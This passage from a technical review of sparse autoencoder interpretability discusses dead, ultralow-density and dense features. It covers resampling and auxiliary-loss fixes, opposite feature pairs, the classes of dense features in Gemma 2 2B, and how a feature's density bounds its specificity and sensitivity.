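However, other measurements support the distinction. In small experiments, the two groups were often perfectly separate. They overlapped in autoencoders with many features and a strong L1 penalty, but could still be distinguished by the feature's bias and the dot product of its encoder template and decoder direction. The dot product indicates whether a feature responds to the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. It probably helps because only useful features need these directions to roughly match.

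The cluster also makes a low count of dead features less reassuring. With 8,192 tokens per training step, a feature with a density of $10^{-7}$ activates about once every 1,200 steps, or about ten times in a 12,500-step window, so it is almost never counted as dead even though it contributes next to nothing.

The autoencoder Neel Nanda described in his comment on the paper had an even larger group of rare features. No feature was completely dead, but about 60% had densities below $10^{-4}$. That cutoff is a thousand times higher than the $10^{-7}$ peak, so these features may not be the same kind as those at the peak.

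Nanda's rare features had almost identical encoder templates, but their decoder directions had little in common. 97.5% of the features had an encoder template with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average, which explains how one input could activate nearly all of them. Nanda could not work out what the shared template detected, and removing the whole group lowered a measure of reconstruction quality only from 92% to 91%. However, a second autoencoder with a different random seed learned almost the same template, which suggests that the template reflects some property of the language model. When Nanda prevented the autoencoder from using the template's direction, a new rare group formed around another direction.

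One explanation is that such features are gradually dying. If a feature does nothing for the reconstruction, the L1 penalty lowers its score, but only when the feature activates, so the decline slows as the feature gets rarer. With 8,192 tokens per step, a feature with a density of $10^{-4}$ is active nearly once per step, a thousand times as often as one with a density of $10^{-7}$. If so, the measured density mostly reflects when training stopped. This could also explain the shared template, because features that all become less active on the same data could end up pointing in the same rarely used direction.

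The evidence is mixed. Bricken and colleagues found that more of the ultralow-density features died with longer training, as the explanation predicts. In Nanda's run, however, the densities of the rare features began to rise from below $10^{-5}$ late in training, after about 1.6 billion tokens, and by 2 billion tokens most were between $10^{-4.5}$ and $10^{-4}$. This isn't what one would expect if the features were dying, although Nanda was periodically resetting the rarest ones, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

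Gao and colleagues found that the logarithms of their features' densities followed an approximately normal distribution, with one peak rather than two. Their TopK autoencoders have no L1 penalty to push activations towards zero, and their training method intervenes when a feature has been inactive for 10 million tokens. Both could prevent a group of rarely active features from forming. But they counted activations over only 15 million tokens, in which a feature with a density of $10^{-7}$ would be active once or twice, so their histogram could not have clearly shown a peak at that density.

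Features that never or almost never activate can form without an L1 penalty. *SynthSAEBench* trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on artificial data and found more dead features when L0 was low. Many of these still activated occasionally, but far too rarely to count as alive. The paper suggests that training had settled on a poor solution.

### Why a silent feature stays silent

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in the weight would affect the loss. For a ReLU autoencoder, the gradient for the encoder template $w_i$ of feature $i$ is

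$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \sum_n \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i(x_n)}\;\mathbf{1}[z_i(x_n) > 0]\;(x_n - b_d)$$

where $z_i(x_n)$ is the feature's score on input $n$. If the score is never positive, every term is zero and the template does not change. The decoder direction doesn't change either, because its gradient is multiplied by the feature's activation. In a TopK autoencoder, the score also has to be among the K highest. A silent feature therefore can't recover unless other parts of the autoencoder change around it.

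A few bad updates can stop a feature from activating. This fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that more dead features are associated with a high learning rate, small batches, repetitive data and the choice of optimiser. Competition between features also contributes. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead when they trained about 2 million on GPT-2 small, with 32 active per token and no countermeasures. They also cite an Anthropic autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive. Dead features use computing time and make the reconstruction worse.

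### Resampling and the auxiliary loss

Bricken and colleagues replaced dead features during training, a procedure they call resampling:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the features that were not active in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. Give each input a chance of selection proportional to its squared loss, so that an input with twice the loss is four times as likely to be chosen.
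4. For each dead feature, draw an input, scale it to length one and make it the feature's decoder direction.
5. Use the same vector as the encoder template, but with only 20% of the average length of the live features' templates. Set the bias to zero.
6. Reset the optimiser's stored averages for all the changed weights.

Each replacement starts as a detector for one badly reconstructed input. Its short template keeps its first activations weak, so it interferes less with the other features. The loss still jumped after each round of resampling, and resampling too often made training diverge. The last round came 100,000 steps into a million-step run, so features that died later stayed dead.

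The method of Gao and colleagues works continuously. They compute the error that the active features leave behind, $e = x - \hat{x}$, then use dead features to predict it. On each input, they take the dead features with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and decode these into an estimate $\hat{e}$. The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L} + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. The dead features do not contribute to the reconstruction itself, but they now have a gradient, which moves them towards whatever the live features are missing. Once a feature's score is high enough, it joins the top K and becomes an ordinary feature. The extra term adds about 10% to the computing cost. Gao and colleagues also start each encoder template parallel to its decoder direction. With both measures, only 7% of the features in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million,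 were dead.

Later experiments confirm that the auxiliary loss greatly reduces the number of dead features. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on 50 million tokens from the language model Qwen3-8B. Without the auxiliary loss, between 61% and 83% of features were dead, depending on the layer. In a larger dictionary trained with the loss, almost none were. Switching the encoder to cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the activation vector, also helped. Without the auxiliary loss, it lowered the share of dead features to between 28% and 72% on Qwen3-8B, and from 54–69% to at most 0.1% on Gemma-2-2B.

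The auxiliary loss can take a long time to work when few features are active. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), autoencoders with a low K needed much more data to eliminate dead features, particularly in large dictionaries, and some never eliminated them all. Dead features are now rare in autoencoders trained on language models at more ordinary settings. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* reports at most 3 dead features out of 16,384 at its recorded checkpoints.

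Because a revived feature is not necessarily a good one, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports both how many of each autoencoder's features are dead and how well the autoencoder recovers the rare features in a dataset where the true ones are known. Training recipes designed to prevent inactive features recovered the true features substantially better than the original recipes, but another design, BeFOND, recovered the rare ones best. The recipes also differed in their learning rates and L0, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reviving features.

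### Why some models produce many more dead features

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) found that the same training setup left almost no features dead on GPT-2 but 72% dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. In the protein model ESM3, the share ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer.

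They trace most of the difference to the average activation vector, $\mu$. At the start of training, when the biases are zero, a feature's score is

$$z_i = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every input, while the second depends on the input. Suppose one entry of the activation vector is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with a weight of −0.01 on that entry starts with a score of −10, and the other entries vary too little to offset that, so the feature is never active. A feature with a weight of +0.01 starts at +10 and is active on every input. Most features are therefore either always active or never active before training begins.

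The ratio $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each entry, measures how severe the problem is. For randomly chosen templates, Simon and colleagues derive the probability that a feature's score is negative on all of 100,000 inputs:

$$P = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is practically zero when $\gamma$ is 1, about 20% when it is 5, and 39% when it is 15. It can't exceed 50%, because half of all random templates point towards the mean. TopK leaves many more features dead, because a feature must also outscore nearly all the others. With 64 of 8,192 features active and $\gamma$ at 15, the equivalent formula gives 98%, the same share observed on AlphaFold3 before training. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and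 the share of features that TopK left dead was 0.89.

Training can undo this damage, but much faster for some features than for others. In artificial data with $\gamma$ at 20, features that had positive scores but were not selected by TopK revived within about 200,000 steps, as the dominant features shrank. Features with permanently negative scores could revive only when the autoencoder's bias learned to subtract the mean. With $\gamma$ at 30 or more, the bias had moved only 50–70% of the way to the mean after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of features were still dead.

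Features with negative scores still get no gradient from the auxiliary loss, because it also applies a ReLU. The loss helps indirectly by keeping other features from falling below zero as the competition among features shifts. On one ESM3 layer, it reduced the share of dead features from about 75% to 25%.

Centring the autoencoder, by setting its bias to the average activation vector before training, kept the share of these features near zero and produced a better dictionary. A centred autoencoder with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 features captured 73. The uncentred autoencoder had evidently lost some capacity that it needed for real concepts.

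Centring does not help if nearly all the variation lies in a few directions, because only features aligned with those directions can activate. In the genomic model Evo1, four of 4,096 directions account for 99% of the variance, and about 58% of features were dead after training even with centring. Rescaling all directions to equal variance removed the dead features that centring had left at initialisation.

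The mean also can't explain the 90% that Gao and colleagues saw on GPT-2 small, because they had already set the bias to the geometric median, a kind of average. The size of their dictionary is a likelier reason. With 32 of 2 million features active, the average density is below 0.002%, compared with 0.8% in Simon and colleagues' setup.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a related effect in language models. A few tokens produce extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector, so up to 99.9% of the variance can lie along a single direction. When they removed that direction from Qwen-2.5-7B's activations before training the autoencoder, they counted 7,638 of 14,336 features as alive, up from 5,098. They had subtracted the mean in both cases, so the offset that Simon and colleagues describe does not explain the difference.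 In the standard autoencoder, about 27 of the 64 features active on even an ordinary token were partly aligned with the dominant direction, which left fewer places for other features.

Delisle and Tan, however, counted a feature as "alive" only if it was active on more than about 0.09% of training inputs. A feature active on one token in 10,000 would not qualify, although it would be active a thousand times in the 10-million-token window used by Gao and colleagues. The result therefore shows that more features became fairly frequent, but not how many had been dead.

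### Telling a rare detector from a leftover

The simplest test is to run the autoencoder on more text. This separates silent features from ones that activate occasionally, and it provides examples to examine. The rarest features require a lot of text. At a density of $10^{-7}$, collecting 20 examples takes about 200 million tokens. Larger dictionaries have features for rarer concepts, so testing them requires longer samples.

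Targeted text is much more efficient if the first few examples suggest what a feature detects. Suppose a feature with a density of $10^{-7}$ was active twice, both times on Tibetan script. In 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, it would be active 0.001 times on average. If it is active hundreds of times in 10,000 tokens of Tibetan, the first two examples were not a coincidence. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the feature may detect something narrower, such as one Tibetan word. If a feature has never been active, we have no examples to suggest which text to try.

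A third approach is to retrain the autoencoder with a different random seed and see whether the feature reappears. An early comparison of dictionaries of different sizes, *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, found that some features had a nearly exact match in the larger dictionary, while the rest matched no better than random vectors would. Bricken and colleagues suspected that their ultralow-density cluster partly explained the second group.

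In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2, varying only the seed. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Unstable features, which recurred in at most 5% of runs, had a mean density of 0.18%, compared with 0.44% for stable features, which recurred in at least 95%. The unstable features more often tracked fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them affected reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower density.

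A feature that fails to recur isn't necessarily noise. Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so the autoencoders seem to have divided the same structure in different ways. A real but rare concept could also fail to recur because autoencoders often miss the rarest directions, as Korznikov and colleagues found. Recurrence doesn't prove that a feature is meaningful either, as Nanda's unexplained template shows.

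Recurrence may be more informative at some densities than at others. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied features from a model that predicts molecular structures. Stability was linked to interpretability mainly among less frequent features, while stable and unstable frequent features were about equally hard to interpret. The paper cautions that this range was already known to show the link when it was chosen. The study also left out the rarest fifth of features, and a density of 0.18% is more than 10,000 times that of the ultralow-density cluster, so neither study shows how well the test works for features that almost never activate.

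Finally, researchers can check whether a feature affects the model's predictions. An autoencoder learns only from activation vectors, so effects on the output are independent evidence. When Bricken and colleagues set their Arabic-script feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also forced the feature to its maximum value to test the opposite effect on generated text. They found a counterpart in a second language model with a different seed, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91.

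When measuring the effect of removing a very rare feature, it is important to use only the tokens where the feature is active. If removing it raises the loss by 1 on those tokens and its density is $10^{-7}$, the average loss over all text rises by only $10^{-7}$.

A large effect on the model's predictions also doesn't show that a feature detects something specific. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one damaged those predictions. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 chosen at random. Many of these features partly cancel each other out, so removing one makes predictions worse in general. Removing a detector of Arabic script, by contrast, should make Arabic characters less likely and leave most other predictions alone.

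## Features that activate on a large share of inputs

Most trained autoencoders also have a small group of features that are each active on a tenth, a third or even more than half of all tokens. The usual 10% cut-off for calling a feature dense is a convention, and results can depend on it. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* counts the features above 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% in every layer of Gemma 2 2B. In the first few layers, the counts jump at the 5% and 10% cut-offs but not at 20% or 30%, so many of the extra features there are active on less than 20% of tokens.

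"Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs", by Xiaoqing Sun, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues, is the most detailed study of dense features, which are active on more than a tenth of tokens. At layer 25, the last layer of the model studied, 21 dense features of one type make up 20% of all dense features. This implies that about 105 of the 16,384 features, or 0.6%, are dense, and that on average at least ten of them are active on each token. The proportion of dense features is lower and nearly constant in the middle layers, and it rises in the last two.

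### Artefacts, noisy sums or real properties

One possible explanation for dense features is that they are artefacts of training, since neither TopK nor an ordinary L0 penalty specifically discourages them.

Dense features could also be noisy sums of rare features. Suppose a feature's template partly matches 100 unrelated concepts, each present on 0.2% of tokens. If the concepts are independent, at least one is present on $1 - 0.998^{100}$, or about 18%, of tokens, so the feature would be dense even though each concept is rare.

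Finally, these features could reflect properties that matter on nearly every token, such as position. For example, knowing how long the sentence is so far helps predict a full stop.

If training produces dense features regardless of its data, they should appear whatever activation vectors the autoencoder receives. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B:

1. Train a TopK autoencoder on a billion tokens of web text and find its dense features.
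2. Remove from every activation vector the part that lies in the subspace spanned by these features' directions.
3. Train a new autoencoder on what remains.
4. As a control, repeat the procedure with an equal number of features that are not dense.

The autoencoder trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense features, while the control learned many, as the original had. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. Longer training did not remove dense features, and their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

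This is good evidence that dense features come from something in the activation vectors. It doesn't rule out noisy sums, because removing the subspace would also remove any rare concepts whose directions lie in it. The control is also imperfect, since it matched the number of features but the dense ones probably account for much more of the variation in the vectors.

An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that training from a different random seed changes the individual dense features but leaves the dense subspace much the same. This would be expected from a sparsity constraint. The constraint keeps rare concepts separate because, as with "sidewalktree", describing one of them with mixed features takes two features instead of one. But when two quantities vary on every token, mixed features are active about as often as separate ones, so the constraint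 has little effect on which kind training produces.

A dense feature that nobody can interpret may be a mixture of properties that are each easy to describe. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues raise this possibility and also suspect that some dense features are noisy sums. They consider it an open problem to distinguish these mixtures and sums from genuine dense features.

### Why dense features come in opposite pairs

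Many dense features have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. To measure this, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues compare each feature's encoder template $w_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ with those of every other feature, and take the highest product of the two cosine similarities:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\big[\cos(w_i, w_j)\cdot\cos(d_i, d_j)\big]$$

The product is 1 if both similarities are −1. Two identical features would also score 1, but in practice scores close to 1 occurred only when both similarities were close to −1. The score rises strongly with density, and most features with densities above 30% score above 0.9. The same trend appeared in GPT-2, in both TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, and at an earlier layer of Gemma.

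The pairs arise because an ordinary autoencoder's activations can't be negative. Suppose every activation vector contains an amount $q$ of some direction $v$, and $q$ is positive on some tokens and negative on others. A feature with direction $v$ can only add positive amounts, so the autoencoder needs a second feature with direction $-v$ for the negative ones:

$$q = \max(q, 0) - \max(-q, 0)$$

At most one of the two terms is nonzero on any token. If $q$ follows a standard normal distribution and both features have a cutoff of 0.5, each feature is active on 31% of tokens, and neither is active on the remaining 38%. A single quantity present on every token therefore looks like two features, each active on about a third of tokens and never both at once.

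The autoencoder's bias determines what counts as zero, so it partly determines how the activity divides between the two features. Without a cutoff, each has a density of 50% if zero is at the average of $q$. If the bias moves zero up by one standard deviation, the densities become 16% and 84%, although the language model has not changed. An L1 penalty favours the even split because the total activation is the average distance from zero, which is smallest when zero is at the median.

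*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains the pairs using a solvable model in which all the data lie along one line. In this account, the training objective produces the pairing, so the pairing isn't evidence that the language model has two separate concepts. This doesn't imply that the underlying quantity is an artefact.

An autoencoder that allows negative activations can replace each pair with a single feature. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on artificial data built from opposite pairs. An ordinary autoencoder learned two directions per pair, while the sign-aware version, with half as many features, learned one and used the sign to distinguish the two cases. A signed feature has the combined density of the pair it replaces, which would be 62% in the example above, so densities from the two designs are not comparable.

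Opposite directions can also belong to two unrelated concepts. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored rare concepts this way to save dimensions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes a network in which two input features had directions with a cosine similarity of −0.9998. The autoencoder learned a single direction for both, which was active on every test input containing one and on none containing the other. Because the matching procedure ignored signs, it wrongly counted both features as recovered.

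A histogram of projections onto the direction that paired features share can help distinguish two rare concepts from a single quantity such as position. Nearly all projections would be close to zero for two rare concepts, while a quantity such as position would spread them over a wide range. Knowing that the features are never active together is less informative, because two concepts that share an axis partly cancel when they occur on the same token.

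### What dense features respond to

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues sorted the dense features of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 features per layer. Each class has an automated test:

| Class | What the test measures | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Above 0.4 in either direction |
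| Context-binding | Share of changed completions that match the direction of steering | Above 75% |
| Entropy-regulating | Share of the template's length in the ten directions that least affect next-token scores | Above 0.2 |
| First-letter | Share of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, that start with the same character | At least 90% |
| Part-of-speech | How well "is a meaningful word" predicts whether the feature is active | AUC above 0.75 |
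| Principal-component | Cosine similarity with the direction of greatest variance | Above 0.75 |

Features that track position within a sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10, while features that track position within the whole text occur throughout the model. These findings are based on correlations measured over 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. One paragraph feature did not respond to line breaks that the researchers inserted just for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph boundaries. Sentence and paragraph features are hard to tell apart because full stops and line breaks often occur together.

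Some features in the middle layers, called context-binding features, stay active over long stretches of text but respond to different things in different texts. For example, a pair of these features at layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from press conferences in another.

To test whether this affects what the model writes, the researchers had it continue a text normally and then with each feature of the pair strengthened. A second language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the passages that had activated one feature or the other. For the best pairs, more than three quarters of the changed judgements went in the intended direction, where roughly half would be expected if strengthening a feature had no effect. The second model rated 2–5% of the continuations unclear when it was given example passages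 from the same text, and 53–80% when the examples came from other texts.

The model may use these directions as temporary storage for the current topic. If so, no fixed label could describe such a feature, and neither "specific" nor "general" would fit. The experiment can't rule out that the features instead represent some abstract property that nobody has identified.

**Entropy-regulating.** The unembedding matrix turns the model's final activation vector into a score for every possible next token. Some directions barely affect these scores. The test for this category is whether an unusually large part of a feature's template lies in the ten least influential directions. A random template would have about 0.07 of its length there, and 99.6% of features at layer 25 are below 0.2. Three quarters of the features above 0.2 are dense, and these make up 40% of the dense features at that layer.

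These directions can still affect predictions indirectly, because the model rescales the vector to a standard size before computing the scores. Suppose two tokens' scores differ by 2, giving probabilities of 88% and 12%. If a component in one of these directions doubles the vector's length, the rescaling halves the difference to 1, and the probabilities become 73% and 27%, which makes the prediction less certain, or higher in entropy.

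Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed these directions one at a time. Some changed the entropy of the model's output much more than 50 randomly chosen features did, and the largest effect shrank substantially when they held the rescaling factor fixed. The activations of one pair also correlated strongly with the output entropy. Other features in the class had almost no effect, so passing the test doesn't establish that a feature regulates entropy.

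**First-letter features** raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Of the 114 at layer 25, the model's final layer, 21 are dense. The dense features for single letters include those for U (density 0.11), I (0.13), C and D (0.14), and R and T (0.16). Features for longer beginnings, such as "br", "sl" and "cu", work the same way but have densities of only about 0.006. No first-letter features are dense at earlier layers.

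In a comparison of feature activations with part-of-speech labels for about 200,000 tokens, individual categories such as "verb" predicted activity poorly. A broader category of "meaningful words" (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) had an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense features in early layers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC here is the average of the share of a feature's active tokens that are meaningful words and the share of its inactive tokens that are not, so a score of 0.8 still leaves many exceptions.

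**Principal-component features.** One pair of dense features with opposite directions reconstructed most of the first principal component, the direction along which the activation vectors vary most. The other dense features were only weakly related to the first five components. Changing L0 or the dictionary size did not remove the opposite pair or add many others like it.

Delisle and Tan found that other models do not follow this pattern. They used their own TopK autoencoders to look for features closely aligned with the first component in ten language models. Gemma-2-2B had two, which may be the same kind of pair. Four models had one, and five had none. In every model, between 38 and 106 partly aligned features helped rebuild the component, and almost none recurred with a different seed.

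TopK limits how many features are active but not how strongly, so an autoencoder can represent a component using features that don't align with it. For example, two features whose directions lie 60 degrees to either side of the component can rebuild it exactly, because their sideways parts cancel, but they need twice the total activation of one aligned feature. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on total activation to TopK autoencoders for GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in another run rose from 6% to 95%, while average L0 barely changed.

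### How much the classes explain

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features. Coverage varies by layer. At layer 25, the entropy and first-letter classes could account for up to 60% of the dense features, if the classes don't overlap. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, since the researchers chose them to illustrate the pattern, and some features pass more than one test. The classification is based on one model, with one dictionary size and one L0 at each layer.

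Work on a different kind of network also suggests that some dense features are meaningful. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Josh Batson examined the ten densest features of a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the outputs of a model's layers instead of rebuilding an activation vector. Chen and Batson found plausible interpretations for six of the ten features, though they had often assumed that dense features were noise. Several concerned punctuation or grammar, including features for content words, line breaks, commas, and places where a sentence could end.

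They were surprised that these features existed, because a dictionary of 30 million features has enough room to split them into rarer ones. This made them suspect that the other four also have an interpretable role. The note is informal, and ten features are a small sample.

They found no opposite pairs. The two features closest to complementary in meaning, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it might, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. This is consistent with the explanation above. A pair of autoencoder features reconstructs a quantity that varies in two directions, but there is no similar reason for a transcoder's features to have opposite effects on later layers.

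The evidence from outside language models is less encouraging. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* reports that almost no feature in its high-frequency band had a clear interpretation. The band is defined relative to the other features in the dictionary, so its features may not be dense by the 10% definition.

### Dense solutions at large K

Gao and colleagues trained a 2,048-feature autoencoder with K at 512, which is extreme because it is not far below the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's activation vectors. As K rose through lower values, removing a single feature generally affected a narrower range of next-token scores, but at 512 the range was wider.

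At this setting, an autoencoder could reconstruct the vectors well by copying principal component analysis, which describes every vector using the same set of directions. It could assign a pair of opposite features to each of the 512 principal components with the most variance. This would take 1,024 features, which fit easily in a dictionary of 2,048. Exactly one feature in each pair would be active on every token, so their average density would be 50%. This solution would not separate any rare concepts.

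Copying principal components works much less well when K is small, because each token can use only a few of them. Delisle and Tan found that autoencoders with 64 active features reconstructed the activity outside the first component better than 64 principal components did, even when the components were chosen separately for each token. An autoencoder that learns directions for rarer patterns therefore has an advantage at the settings researchers normally use.

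The dense features of a large-K autoencoder can still score well on automated interpretability tests. Gao and colleagues found their 2,048-feature autoencoder easy to explain on average, because a dense pattern is trivial to describe. For example, if a feature is active on 90% of tokens, the description "active on every token" is right 90% of the time. But that description doesn't explain why the activation is strong on some tokens and weak on others, and this variation may hold all the information.

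### Whether to penalise dense features

Smith and colleagues, who proposed the quadratic penalty, consider an unexplained dense feature a bigger problem than an unexplained rare one because it activates on far more prompts. They also allow that some dense features may be pathological and others legitimate. If so, a penalty based on frequency alone would wrongly penalize the legitimate ones too.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues object that dense features reflect something the language model really represents. They prefer methods that don't require every feature to be sparse, such as autoencoders that reserve some capacity for dense subspaces. Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both the penalty and the paper that criticises it. In the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the researchers behind the penalty also said they would welcome a more principled approach, such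 as learning to interpret dense features or training autoencoders differently.

The retraining experiment shows that part of the activation vector gives rise to dense features, which is compatible with the penalty experiment's finding that an autoencoder can reconstruct the vector almost as well using rarer ones. For example, an ordinary autoencoder might represent position in a text of 1,024 tokens with one feature for early tokens and another for late tokens. A penalised one could instead use twelve features, each active on a different stretch of about 85 tokens and so with a density of about 8%. Each of the twelve would be easy to label, but someone who examined only one would not learn that the model represents position as a continuous quantity. Changing the model's representation of position would also require adjusting several features together.

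Properties such as position and output entropy could help settle the question, because researchers can measure them without an autoencoder. They could train autoencoders with and without the penalty on the same activation vectors, then compare how many features it takes to read off or change such a property, and how much else changes with it. If the penalty cuts a continuous quantity into pieces, the penalised autoencoder would need more features. If a dense feature is a noisy sum, the penalty should replace it with rarer features that have distinct meanings and recur in other training runs. The answer could well differ between dense features.

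Delisle and Tan removed the first principal component before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards, as an alternative to penalising dense activity or leaving the autoencoder to represent it. In the eight models where important features had recurred poorly, the share of the top 50 that recurred in another run rose from 4–48% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction of everything outside the component improved in every model where they measured it, by 0.8% to 34%. Automated interpretability scores for the most important features rose in GPT-2, Qwen and three Pythia models, but fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

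This is close to what Sun, Stolfo and colleagues recommend, but it handles only one direction, and most of the dense features they studied have little to do with that direction. High-variance directions also don't always produce dense features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the features that reconstruct the first component activate almost only on the first token of a text.

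## Whether a rarely active feature is a specific detector

A low density shows that a feature is rarely active, but not that it detects something narrow. Three other properties matter. Specificity is the share of a feature's activations where its concept is present. Sensitivity is the share of the concept's occurrences where the feature is active. Breadth is how varied the activating inputs are.

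Statisticians define "specificity" differently, as how often a detector is inactive when the concept is absent. By that definition, nearly every rare feature is specific. For example, a feature that activates on a random 0.1% of tokens is inactive on 99.9% of tokens that are not in Arabic script. Its specificity for Arabic script is therefore 99.9%, even though it is inactive just as often on tokens in Arabic script.

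### How density limits specificity

The share of tokens on which a feature is active and its concept is present can be calculated in two ways. One is to take the tokens that activate the feature and keep those with the concept. The other is to take the tokens with the concept and keep those that activate the feature. The results must be equal:

$$\text{density} \times \text{specificity} = \text{base rate} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

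Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, which gives an upper limit on specificity. The same reasoning gives a limit on sensitivity:

$$\text{specificity} \le \frac{\text{base rate}}{\text{density}}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} \le \frac{\text{density}}{\text{base rate}}$$

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the data of Bricken and colleagues, so the limits for an Arabic-script feature are:

| Density | Highest possible specificity | Highest possible sensitivity |
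|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 100% |
| 1% | 13% | 100% |
| 0.13% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 7.7% |

A feature active on 1% of tokens therefore can't be a specific detector of Arabic script. Low density makes specificity possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a rarely active feature may never be active on Arabic. The five invented features below all have a density of 0.1%.

| What activates the feature | Label | Base rate | Specificity | Sensitivity |
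|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token in one script | That script | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Two unrelated things, equally often | One of the two | 0.05% | 50% | 100% |
| Some of the commas | Commas | 4% | 100% | 2.5% |
| Many descriptions of deception, and some other text | Deception | 0.2% | 80% | 40% |
| Random tokens | Any concept with a base rate of 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |

Specificity also depends on how broad the label is. Every feature is 100% specific to "some text", since that label fits every token. Dividing specificity by the concept's base rate helps account for this, because it shows how many times more common the concept is among the feature's activations than in general. The result is 1 for both "some text" and the random feature in the table.

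### The Arabic-script feature

Arabic script is a convenient test case because a program can recognise it from the character codes. Bricken and colleagues scored each token by how much more likely it is in Arabic script than in the data as a whole, then compared the scores with the feature's activations. Of the tokens that activated the feature, 81% were Arabic. The share was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% when its activation was above 5.

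Arabic makes up 0.13% of the data but 81% of the feature's activations (its specificity), so it is about 620 times as common among the activations as in the data overall. Three quarters of the weakest activations are on other text, but Arabic is still about 190 times as common among them as in the data overall.

The identity also limits the feature's density. Even if the feature were active on every Arabic token, its density would be only 0.13%/0.81, or 0.16%. Its actual density must be lower, because it misses some Arabic tokens. In one sample, it was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and another Arabic feature was active on exactly those five. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the feature is typically active only on the second.

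Bricken and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activation and the Arabic score over 40 million tokens, which reflects both kinds of error. If the feature and the concept were both either on or off, and both rare, the correlation would be close to $\sqrt{\text{specificity} \times \text{sensitivity}}$. That would make the sensitivity about 68% and the density about 0.11%. These estimates are rough because the real activations vary in strength, which also affects the correlation.

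### How much information an activation carries

One argument for treating rare features as specific comes from information theory. If all we know is that a feature with density $d$ is active, we can rule out all but a share $d$ of the possible inputs. This gives us $-\log_2 d$ bits of information about the input, or 1 bit for a density of 50%, 10 bits for one in 1,024 and 16.6 bits for one in 100,000.

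This number is an upper limit on what the activation reveals about any particular concept. When a feature is active, the concept becomes more likely by a factor of specificity divided by base rate. The logarithm of this factor measures the evidence for the concept, and the identity shows that it can't exceed $-\log_2 d$:

$$\log_2\frac{\text{specificity}}{\text{base rate}} = \log_2\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{d} \le -\log_2 d$$

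When the Arabic-script feature is active, the token is Arabic 81% of the time, which amounts to about 9.3 bits of evidence. A weak activation provides 7.6 bits and a strong one provides 9.6 bits. Certainty that the token is Arabic would also be 9.6 bits, so a strong activation is nearly as good as reading the token.

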